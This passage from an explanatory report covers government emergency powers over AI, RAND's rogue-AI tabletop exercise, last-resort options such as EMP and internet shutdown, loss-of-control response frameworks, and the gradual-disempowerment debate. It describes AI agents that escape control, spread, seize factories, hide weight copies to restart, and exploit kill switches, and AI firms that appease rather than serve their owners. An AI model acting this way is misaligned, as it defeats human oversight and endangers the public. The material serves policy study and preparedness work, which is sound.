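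A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, a week before Lutnick withdrew it. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked Commerce what evidence it had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

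The order stopped the models within hours, before the government and Anthropic had agreed on what was wrong. It stopped them only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. A model used only by US citizens inside the country could have kept running.

### China's registration and emergency rules

Since August 2023 China has required companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to pass a security assessment before release. Companies must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values". Regulators use these rules routinely and have published lists of hundreds of registered services. They can also inspect a service, require the company to explain its training data and algorithms, and order it to suspend the service. The rules do not apply to AI that a company uses but does not offer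 to the public, so they would not cover most industrial controllers.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. Guidelines from September 2025 divide incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and advise companies on how to prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from them. Zhang and colleagues argue that China's current measures mainly address harmful content and security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped.

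The guidelines are advisory, and there is little public evidence of how officials would apply them. After the robotaxi outage in Wuhan, officials reportedly ordered inspections and froze new permits, neither of which required special AI emergency rules.

China's general rules on cyber incidents may matter more for infrastructure. Since November 2025, operators of critical systems have had to report sufficiently serious incidents to the police and their sector's authority within one hour. The definition of an incident covers software faults as well as attacks, so an operator does not have to know the cause before reporting.

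### A grid controller that misbehaves at 2 a.m.

Suppose that in 2028 a regional grid operator uses an AI model, running on the vendor's servers, to set how much electricity each power station generates. At 2 a.m. the model starts sending stations commands to reduce output, although demand is steady. No one has lost power yet, and the engineer on duty cannot tell whether the cause is a bad sensor, an intruder or the model itself.

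An engineer at a grid operator can disconnect an AI dispatcher faster than any official can order the disconnection. Under the EU's AI Act, the operator must suspend a high-risk dispatcher once there is reason to think it endangers people, and must inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority. If the dispatcher is excluded from the high-risk category because the grid needs it to function, the operator has no such duty under the Act.

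If the engineer hesitates, the quickest outside order would probably come from elsewhere in the electricity system. In 2003 it was unclear whether MISO could give FirstEnergy orders. Mandatory US standards now require grid operators to follow a reliability coordinator's instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. The coordinator could order the stations to raise their output again, whatever instructions the AI has sent them. In China, lower-level dispatch centres must obey higher ones under State Council rules that long predate AI dispatchers. European transmission operators have similar emergency procedures, though powers over a private company's software vary from country to country.

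AI regulators would be slower. A European market surveillance authority would have to evaluate the dispatcher before using Article 79. The US energy secretary would need a written finding from the president to use section 215A, and the president would have to be persuaded that an intruder was involved.

The operator's first reporting deadline depends on what has happened. EU cybersecurity law requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, including one that could cause severe disruption but hasn't yet. China's one-hour deadline applies if the incident is serious enough. A US utility must alert the Energy Department within an hour if, for example, it has an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes. If the engineer disconnects the dispatcher before anyone loses power, the utility may not have to report the near miss to the federal government, even though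 other utilities could learn from it.

Getting the weights would take longer still, because the vendor has them, not the grid operator, and no authority could expect to learn much from them before morning. In the United States, grid regulators can demand records from the utility, but investigators would probably need a court order or a subpoena to compel an unwilling vendor. The European Commission could seek access if the dispatcher used a general-purpose model, and a national authority could argue, with uncertain success, that its product-safety powers entitle it to access. Chinese law obliges network operators to give the police technical help in national security and criminal cases, and the state owns the main grid companies, so officials there would probably meet the least resistance.

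A foreign government could also switch the dispatcher off. A European grid operator that had built its dispatcher on Fable 5 would have lost it on 12 June 2026, however well it was working, because of a letter from the US commerce secretary. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI critical infrastructure and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

Most other countries are probably less prepared than these three jurisdictions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report, found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in how risk information is shared across borders.

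### Objections to wider powers

AI companies worry that officials will shut down useful systems over minor faults. Anthropic argued that almost no advanced model could stay on sale if one narrow way around its safeguards justified a recall. Many security professionals also opposed the June order because defenders use these models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A shutdown order for a water network could be more harmful, because it might remove a working controller that staff no longer know how to replace.

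Companies may also become less open with officials who can switch off their products. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI labs from being transparent with the government about their models. Security is another reason for companies to resist inspections, because anyone who stole a copy of a model's weights from an inspector's computer could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

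Civil-liberties objections are mostly about secrecy, discrimination and speech. Lutnick's letter was private, gave no specific evidence and applied to people because of their nationality. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the government was too worried about security or was using the law to target Anthropic. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. The customer that sued Commerce argued that AI output resembles the books and other "informational materials" that Congress has protected from some sanctions. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for AI labs whenever a weakness is found.

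These arguments count more against the June order than against emergency powers in general. Anthropic supports a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a standard way to evaluate models. Officials had no suitable law and used the closest one they had, even though the president had signed an order just ten days earlier that ruled out mandatory licensing, as Axios noted in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

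A law could limit such a power as Section 215A does, by requiring a written finding from the president and having orders expire after 15 days. Similar limits would have forced the government to justify the last three of the 18 days it kept Fable 5 offline, but would not have prevented the first 15. A mistaken order to disconnect a grid controller could cause damage within the first hour, long before it expired.

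## RAND's simulated AI attack on infrastructure

A legal power to order a shutdown helps officials only if they can work out what to shut down. In 2025 RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players had to work this out during an invented crisis. In the scenario, AI agents attack vehicles, robots, water systems and power systems, and the players advise the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise over two months beginning that spring.

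An earlier paper, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), examined whether the federal government could detect and respond to several AI threats, including loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining it is hard or impossible.

### Two turns of a crisis

Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Each player represented the interests of an assigned department but did not have to imitate its real head. RAND told them to assume that technology and world politics had not changed much since 2025.

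In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the equipment that controls water and power. An intelligence report describes similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and no one knows what their goals are.

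### Why attribution came first

All four groups debated who was behind the attack, because the answer determined what they would recommend. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response, partly to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, the United States would have to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

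The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help in shutting down networks. The responses to terrorists and to a rogue AI conflict less, since both would benefit from Chinese cooperation. If officials could rule out China as the attacker, they might then ask for its help before they knew whether terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible.

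Players also wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. The answer could affect their legal powers, because the energy secretary's emergency powers over the grid do not cover an AI system that fails by itself.

They also worried about further attacks, and not knowing whether more were coming made them favour aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. This gave them a reason to act before they had identified the attacker, although they also had reason to wait.

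After a week, RAND told the players what was behind the attack, so the exercise did not test whether officials could work it out themselves. That may take longer than a week, given that OpenAI took nine days in 2026 to recognise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Steps that did not depend on the attacker

The players identified several "no-regret" steps that they thought were right no matter who was to blame. These were strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

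A plan to disable robots has few drawbacks until someone uses it, but isolating a data centre could cause serious harm if, for example, it runs the controller for a water network. The players knew that emergency measures would have wide social and economic effects, and they asked for better estimates of those effects.

### What players found missing

Players wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug before the attackers reached it. Without one, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. But officials can't use a list of sectors to determine which pumping stations an attacker could reach, or which of them could run without their computers.

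They also wanted a way to shut down the riskiest machines and leave the rest running. All four groups doubted that the government could do this. It would have to know which machines were in use and work with the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad. Some players thought the shutdown switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, in case an attacker controlled the software. Physical switches, like the manual override in California's robotaxis, work only if someone can reach each machine. Remote switches would be faster, but an attacker might learn to use them. In two runs, players worried that putting such switches in many networked products could threaten security and civil rights.

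Players wanted to capture copies of the agents, study them quickly and trace their owner. They weren't sure whether the government should build its own team for this or arrange help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Either way, officials would depend on the owners of the affected networks to learn what the agents were doing.

Most of the players' plans for the second turn required the government to coordinate with companies and other countries. Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, trusted way to communicate. All four groups wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care, because the existing systems might be beyond repair.

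All four also wanted to set up a channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI before any crisis. The Chinese government may be receptive. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reads the mention of AI security in China's national emergency plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. But the players also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, and American officials might struggle to threaten and reassure the same government at once.

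Some of the players' wishes conflicted. In every run, some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, so they wanted AI research to continue during the emergency. This would be difficult if officials were also isolating data centres. Two groups discussed what the public should do and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

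Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as far as it does in the second turn. These players believed that the United States had neither a plan nor the means to respond to such an attack.

### What four runs can show

Fifty people took part, and about a third of them were current or former government officials.

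| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Eleven of the 17 officials took part in the last run. The third run had only one official, alongside 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues do not say how many of the 17 were still in government. The agencies they list are the departments of defence, state, the treasury and commerce, and the intelligence services, but not Homeland Security, which includes CISA, or the Energy Department, which holds the emergency powers over the grid. They also do not mention any engineers from utilities or robot manufacturers, although much of what the players asked for would require those companies' help.

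Players treated attribution as important partly because RAND hid the attacker's identity in the first turn and asked them how to respond to the uncertainty. Their judgments about which responses were incompatible are more informative. RAND's staff also ran the sessions, took the notes and decided afterwards which issues had mattered most, and some of its analysts were players.

The exercise provides some evidence of what officials would ask for in the first hours of a crisis, because a short meeting of people who have had no time to prepare is a reasonable imitation of a real crisis meeting. It provides no evidence about how likely such a crisis is. Smith and colleagues chose loss of control because its possible harm is so large, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how it might happen.

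RAND has since held sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members, as described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI claims to have run hundreds of simulations of AI crises. More sessions can show whether other groups want the same things, but not whether those things would work. Smith and colleagues plan to get closer to an answer by giving players some of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution, and seeing whether they help.

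### Electromagnetic pulse

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper by one of the exercise's authors, examines three last resorts. Vermeer chose options that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He assumes that the AI has spread worldwide or is about to, and that it threatens the survival of the US government or of humanity.

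An electromagnetic pulse of this kind comes from a nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground. The fastest part of the pulse creates a voltage in any metal conductor, and the voltage is higher in longer wires. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which puts 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and could destroy small components connected to it.

Buildings weaken the pulse, however. Metal siding and a lack of windows would cut the field to a tenth, and large computing centres, the most likely targets, may be particularly well protected. A bigger warhead would not help much because the field levels off near its peak. Nobody could know how much damage the pulse would do to real equipment without detonating a warhead.

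It would also take many warheads. An explosion generally has to be less than 100 kilometres up to reach peak strength on the ground, and then only about 100,000 square kilometres below it receive more than three-quarters of the peak. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and the length of the gaps needed is unknown.

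A slower part of the pulse could do catastrophic damage to power lines and transformers. People would lose the electricity, phones and computers they needed to fight the AI, which might survive in shielded robots or restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold. If officials knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power to those data centres with much less harm.

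### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet could stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it, and the US government could not easily carry out any of them alone.

The internet consists of many separate networks that tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the companies that run the largest networks all withdrew these announcements at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. The government would need control of nearly all these companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change, and a capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks.

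Officials could instead target the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This concentration may make the system the easier target, but many other servers keep copies of the root servers' information, so most lookups might not fail until a day after the root servers shut down. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, because the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

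The third way is to disconnect the physical links. Traffic passes between networks at more than 1,000 exchange points and crosses oceans through hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though some would still get through over satellites and private connections.

Any of these would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and industrial control systems. Shutting down the internet would also leave the AI on the computers it had already reached, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

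### Using AI against a rogue AI

Vermeer also considers programs that would fight the AI on the computers it had infected. One type, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself between computers and use up processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the AI. It would need to break into computers and keep changing itself faster than the AI could remove it. Ideally, it would have a kill switch so people could stop it after the crisis, but the AI might find the switch and use it. Even if the program worked, hospitals and utilities using the same computers would also lose processing power.

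A hunter/killer AI would search for the rogue AI and delete it. It would be difficult to make the hunter capable enough to win while keeping it under human control. Restrictions might make it too weak, but without them people might end up with two AI systems they cannot stop. The hunter would have one important advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

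Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but describes them as highly speculative. He suggests trying them first, then restricting the internet, and using a pulse only if both fail. This order makes sense partly because a hunter AI needs working networks to reach infected computers. He concludes that none of the options is reliable, and that governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and agree with other countries in advance on local and national responses.

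### Two response frameworks

Before anyone tries a last resort, someone has to notice that an AI system is out of control and decide that this is an emergency. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment. It found no agreement on the warning signs of loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Tests before release might also miss the danger because models may behave differently in use.

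Somani and colleagues mostly recommend steps for governments and AI companies to take before a crisis. Governments should agree on a definition of loss of control, track large computing resources, consider requiring companies to report incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. AI companies should decide who to alert and when, and rehearse it. The researchers warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

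*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses on what to do after detection. Its framework leaves out detection and verification, and covers only incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It builds on the categories in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Few people work on these questions, and Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so their agreement on some points is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

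Gruetzemacher separates accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene, from incidents in which an AI deliberately resists control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that are easy to reset, like the halts in stock trading. Against a hostile AI, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He sorts both kinds of response into three classes.

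| Class | Against a hostile AI | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human approval at set points |
| 1 | Cutting networks, denying the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up a national network |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

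Officials have to know whether the AI is hostile to choose between the two columns, but in the first turn of Robot Insurgency the players did not even know that an AI was responsible. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that recognising whether an AI is hostile is very important and that his framework doesn't explain how to do it.

Gruetzemacher argues that governments could introduce circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, because power grids and markets already have them, and that a breaker that fails should leave systems disconnected. But disconnection is not always a safe default, because automatic disconnections spread the 2003 blackout.

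Gruetzemacher proposes that officials use each class of measures only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measures would cause. This would discourage them from cutting off a country's electricity over a minor incident. But a hostile AI may be spreading while officials wait for the damage to reach the threshold, and Somani and colleagues warn about late containment, which suggests that the measures might not work by then. Officials would need to estimate how much harm the AI was about to do, with little evidence.

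Containing the AI would not end the emergency, because it might have hidden copies of its weights on home computers and phones, along with a program that monitored the news and restarted the AI once officials relaxed their measures. OpenAI's agents had already used material left behind by earlier agents. Gruetzemacher would use Vermeer's hunter AI mainly after containment, because it cannot immediately cut off the power, networks and computers that a rogue AI needs.

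Gruetzemacher has no response for an AI that is impossible to bring back under control, so he looks for ways to make regaining control possible, even with heavy losses. He suggests designing robots to stop working unless systems under human control regularly renew their permission, with the check built into hardware so software cannot override it. Power stations should keep a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass through a network, and restarting them should require two people. He also wants countries to prepare food and medical supplies for a long shutdown, partly because officials will be more willing to order one if they expect the public to survive it.

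Gruetzemacher considers these measures politically easier than slowing down AI development. They still require manufacturers to change their products before a crisis, and they would achieve less if only some countries adopted them. He says it is unclear which organisations could manage such an ambitious effort.

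## The argument that an autonomous industry could become impossible to stop

In RAND's exercise, AI agents were taking over factories a week after their first attack. In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a slower route, in which companies hand their own factories to AI over several years because it makes business sense. By the time anyone wants to take the factories back, people cannot live without what they produce. Critch's post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several versions of this fictional story, which he calls the production web, to make an argument about competition.

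### The production web

Several technology companies start selling software that analyzes a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff without them. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind, so they automate too, in some cases up to the chief executive.

The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they begin to form their own economy. Materials, property, construction and utility companies trade with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until the group needs nothing from outside. One firm in the group develops software that does engineers' work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. Each firm roughly tries to maximise production,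 but its exact objectives are hidden in the weights of its AI.

Regulators lose track of the firms when the firms stop using ordinary money. Banks run by people are too slow for them, so they pay one another in purely digital currencies. Officials can still audit the firms, but they learn little "without transactions in human currencies to generate a paper trail". The firms' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Lawsuits fail because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, who are benefiting from the low prices.

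People eventually realise that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then nobody can stop the firms, because their factories are well defended and supply basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

A government might avoid this by banning payments it cannot trace. Critch therefore describes another version, in which the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose influence. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments see no way to do this without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The regulators have more information than in the first version, but they still cannot act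 on it.

Critch calls the common element a robust agent-agnostic process, which continues no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, repairing or shutting down one AI system or company might not change where an industry is heading.

### The argument as four premises

Without the story, the argument is roughly this:

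1. Competition rewards firms that delegate decisions to AI.
2. Delegation makes the firms opaque.
3. Once people depend on the firms, nobody can stop them without disaster.
4. No single step on the way looks like a loss of control.

The first three claims are empirical, and the fourth is partly empirical. The claim about competition would be weakened if firms that kept people in charge of major decisions did as well as their more automated rivals for years, in several industries. This could happen because insurers, lenders and customers may avoid a company whose workings nobody can explain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests some useful measurements, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised.

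The stock market offers some support for the claim about opacity, since even simple trading programs have interacted in ways that took months to untangle. But AI agents can leave far more written evidence than a human manager does. Auditors could test the claim by examining an automated firm's records and trying to explain its main decisions, including a few strange ones that the firm had planted. If they regularly succeeded, it would show that a firm can delegate decisions to AI agents without becoming opaque.

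Dependence on AI varies by industry, and owners can measure it by switching the AI off. If a port handled its normal cargo for a week each year without its AI, that would be good evidence against the premise, at least for that port.

The last premise is hard to test in advance because it is about what people would notice. Some steps would be easy to notice, such as dismissing the last crew able to run a power station by hand. If voters or governments blocked such steps, the premise would be false. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism of later scenarios in which people lose control gradually. He says they include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, which could change the outcome, though he doesn't claim that the opponents of AI would win.

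Even if all four premises are true, they show only that an industry would be hard to stop. People would need to stop it only if its firms started acting against their interests. Critics soon asked why firms would do that.

### Christiano's objection and Critch's reply

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what their owners want), replied in the comments on Critch's post. He asked why a company would try to maximise production if its AI served its shareholders. A company with a well-aligned AI would also automate fully, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then give the proceeds to its owners. If food or oxygen were running out, its AI would work to secure them, and an AI chief executive would warn the board well before then. Since none of this happens in the story, Christiano concluded that the individual AI systems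 were already misaligned with their owners, and that this misalignment was the problem to fix.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his example, an AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may make one harder to reach. Critch therefore thought that an extra researcher would do more good by working on how companies and countries can bargain with one another than by making alignment easier.

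To Christiano, an AI that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants was a central example of misalignment. He did not accept that such an AI was only slightly misaligned.

The two agreed that keeping people alive and well would take very few resources in the long run. But Critch worried about the early years, when firms that ignored human needs might grow faster and push out the rest. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would race to give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power. These are personal estimates, not model results.

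Christiano's objection is persuasive about the end of the story, because it is hard to see why an AI that served its owners even moderately well would let them suffocate. It is less persuasive about the middle, where a government faces an industry that it can neither understand nor switch off. The government has that problem whether the cause is faulty AI or company boards that failed to agree.

### Gradual disempowerment

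Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from companies to culture and the state. They argue that institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60 percent of the US economy, and household spending about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, elections and consumer choice might survive but have much less effect.

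Using one institution to correct another might not help. If AI took most jobs, for example, a government could tax the automated firms and share out the money. Citizens would then depend on the government for their income, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, agrees that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. It argues that people would still own the capital, so they would receive the profits even if wages disappeared, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would know they were about to lose control and would have strong reason to agree on how to prevent it. The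 critique therefore treats gradual disempowerment mostly as another view of two familiar dangers, misaligned AI and a small elite holding too much power. It also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for a simple scenario, plausible at every step, that ends with AI systems in power rather than shareholders or dictators. In another online discussion, a defender of the paper offered a model in which two teams of people and AI compete for a week and only the more powerful team survives. One team asks its AI for as much power as possible. The other asks for the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would win and that its people would no longer be in control. A critic rightly asked why both teams could not survive. If a company can lose a little business to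 less careful rivals and still carry on, it can keep people in charge.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that people could lose control even without competition. A single AI with a correctly specified aim of improving human welfare might still find it rational to leave people with authority in name only. If that is right, neither better bargaining between companies nor an AI that pursues the right goal would be enough to keep people in control.

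### What states and owners would still control

In Critch's story, governments mostly watch and send auditors, but real governments have armies, courts, tax offices and control over electricity supplies. Another commenter on his post pointed out that leading powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. There are also few enough of these powers that they could feasibly reach an agreement. The commenter thought this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the leading powers.

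A government can use force to stop an autonomous industry only while it controls that force. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that competition will push armed forces, too, to replace people with AI. A government might then have to rely on an autonomous industry for the weapons it needed to stop that industry.

The law gives governments another advantage. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which favours a legal form for corporations run by AI, responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Courts can also fine a company or take its property, but this works only if officials can find the property and the country can manage without the company.

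Taxing automated firms would give a government a share of their income, but a government that received most of its money from these firms would have a strong reason not to halt them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such governments to oil states that neglect their citizens because they don't need their labour. It recommends taxing AI soon, before governments lose the incentive to look after their people.

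Cutting off electricity may be the most direct means of control, because officials can do it to a factory or data centre without understanding its software. However, Critch's production web includes utilities, so to keep this option a government would have to make sure people could still run the grid without the firms.

Owners also have good reasons to keep their companies understandable. Shareholders who cannot follow what a company does cannot tell whether it is paying them what it owes. But they are interested in their own company, not in how it interacts with all the others.

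### A power market in which only some firms can stop

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules and take authority back, so dependence need not end in disempowerment. Britain's electricity supply can illustrate when taking authority back would be possible. NESO, which runs the country's electricity system, expects Britain to have 5.9 gigawatts more than it needs at peak times in the winter of 2026–27, a margin of about 9.5 percent (*Winter Watch*, 2026). That implies peak demand of about 62 gigawatts and a supply of about 68.

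Suppose 17 companies supply all of a country's electricity, 4 gigawatts each, and each relies on an AI that its staff can no longer replace. The government can halt any one company and still have 64 gigawatts, enough to meet demand. If it halts two, it has 60 and must cut off some customers. If it halts all 17, the country loses power. A regulator who tested the companies one at a time would find that each could stop safely.

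The government could still regain control by halting the companies one at a time. If hiring and training a crew for each company took three months, the last crew would be ready after just over four years. The government could go faster in summer, when demand is lower. The delay might be acceptable if the AI systems were merely wasteful, but not if all 17 shared a dangerous fault.

Dependence on electricity could make the industry impossible to stop only if people could not produce electricity without the AI. If staff could run the power stations by hand, the government could disconnect all 17 AI systems at once and maintain the electricity supply, though electricity would probably cost more.

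Many of Australia's generators withdrew capacity at about the same time in June 2022, without any AI involved. Fuel was expensive, several plants were out of service, and companies offered less electricity to the market as a price cap took effect in one region after another. The Australian Energy Market Operator describes its response in *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022). It forecast that, without intervention, shortfalls would reach up to about a third of peak winter demand. It ordered generators to make capacity available and issued 483 notices connected with such orders during the episode. The capacity under these orders reached almost 5 gigawatts on 14 and 15 June.

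The market's software could not handle so many exceptions. At times, staff had to resolve up to half of the five-minute trading intervals by hand, according to AEMO's *Market suspension FAQs June 2022* (2022). The operator suspended the market on 15 June and did not fully restore it until 24 June. The central system that sends generators their production targets kept working throughout, and the operator never had to cut off customers against their will.

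Australia could therefore stop the trading without cutting off the electricity. Officials who want to halt a production web could try to do the same by ending the firms' deals with one another while keeping their plants running. But the Australian orders worked because the companies had a legal duty to follow them and people who could carry them out. The AER, Australia's energy regulator, later required generators to attend interviews about the capacity they had withdrawn. A fully automated generator might follow the market operator's orders just as readily. If it didn't, the operator would need a crew who could start the plant without the AI.

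## The White House AI task force of 2026

On 4 October 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which now coordinates US federal policy on AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Unlike Australia's market operator, the force has no known power to give a company an order. As an interagency task force, it depends on powers its members already have.

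### The order, the announcement and the charter

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Researchers usually reserve that term for AI far more capable than people, but the order applies it to AI in general. The existing legal definition of AI holds for now. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one to Congress, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

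The trade site ExecutiveGov reports that Trump also directed the creation of the task force in this order. Neither Crowell & Moring nor Gulf News describes such an instruction, and both trace the task force to Trump's announcement five days later. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted at the time that he announced it in a social media post that gave no timeline and did not indicate what authority it would have.

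Clayton, a former SEC chairman, has three vice chairs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, Emil Michael runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor heads the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The group's charter followed on 15 October. The White House has released few details, so most of what is known publicly about it comes from press reports. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

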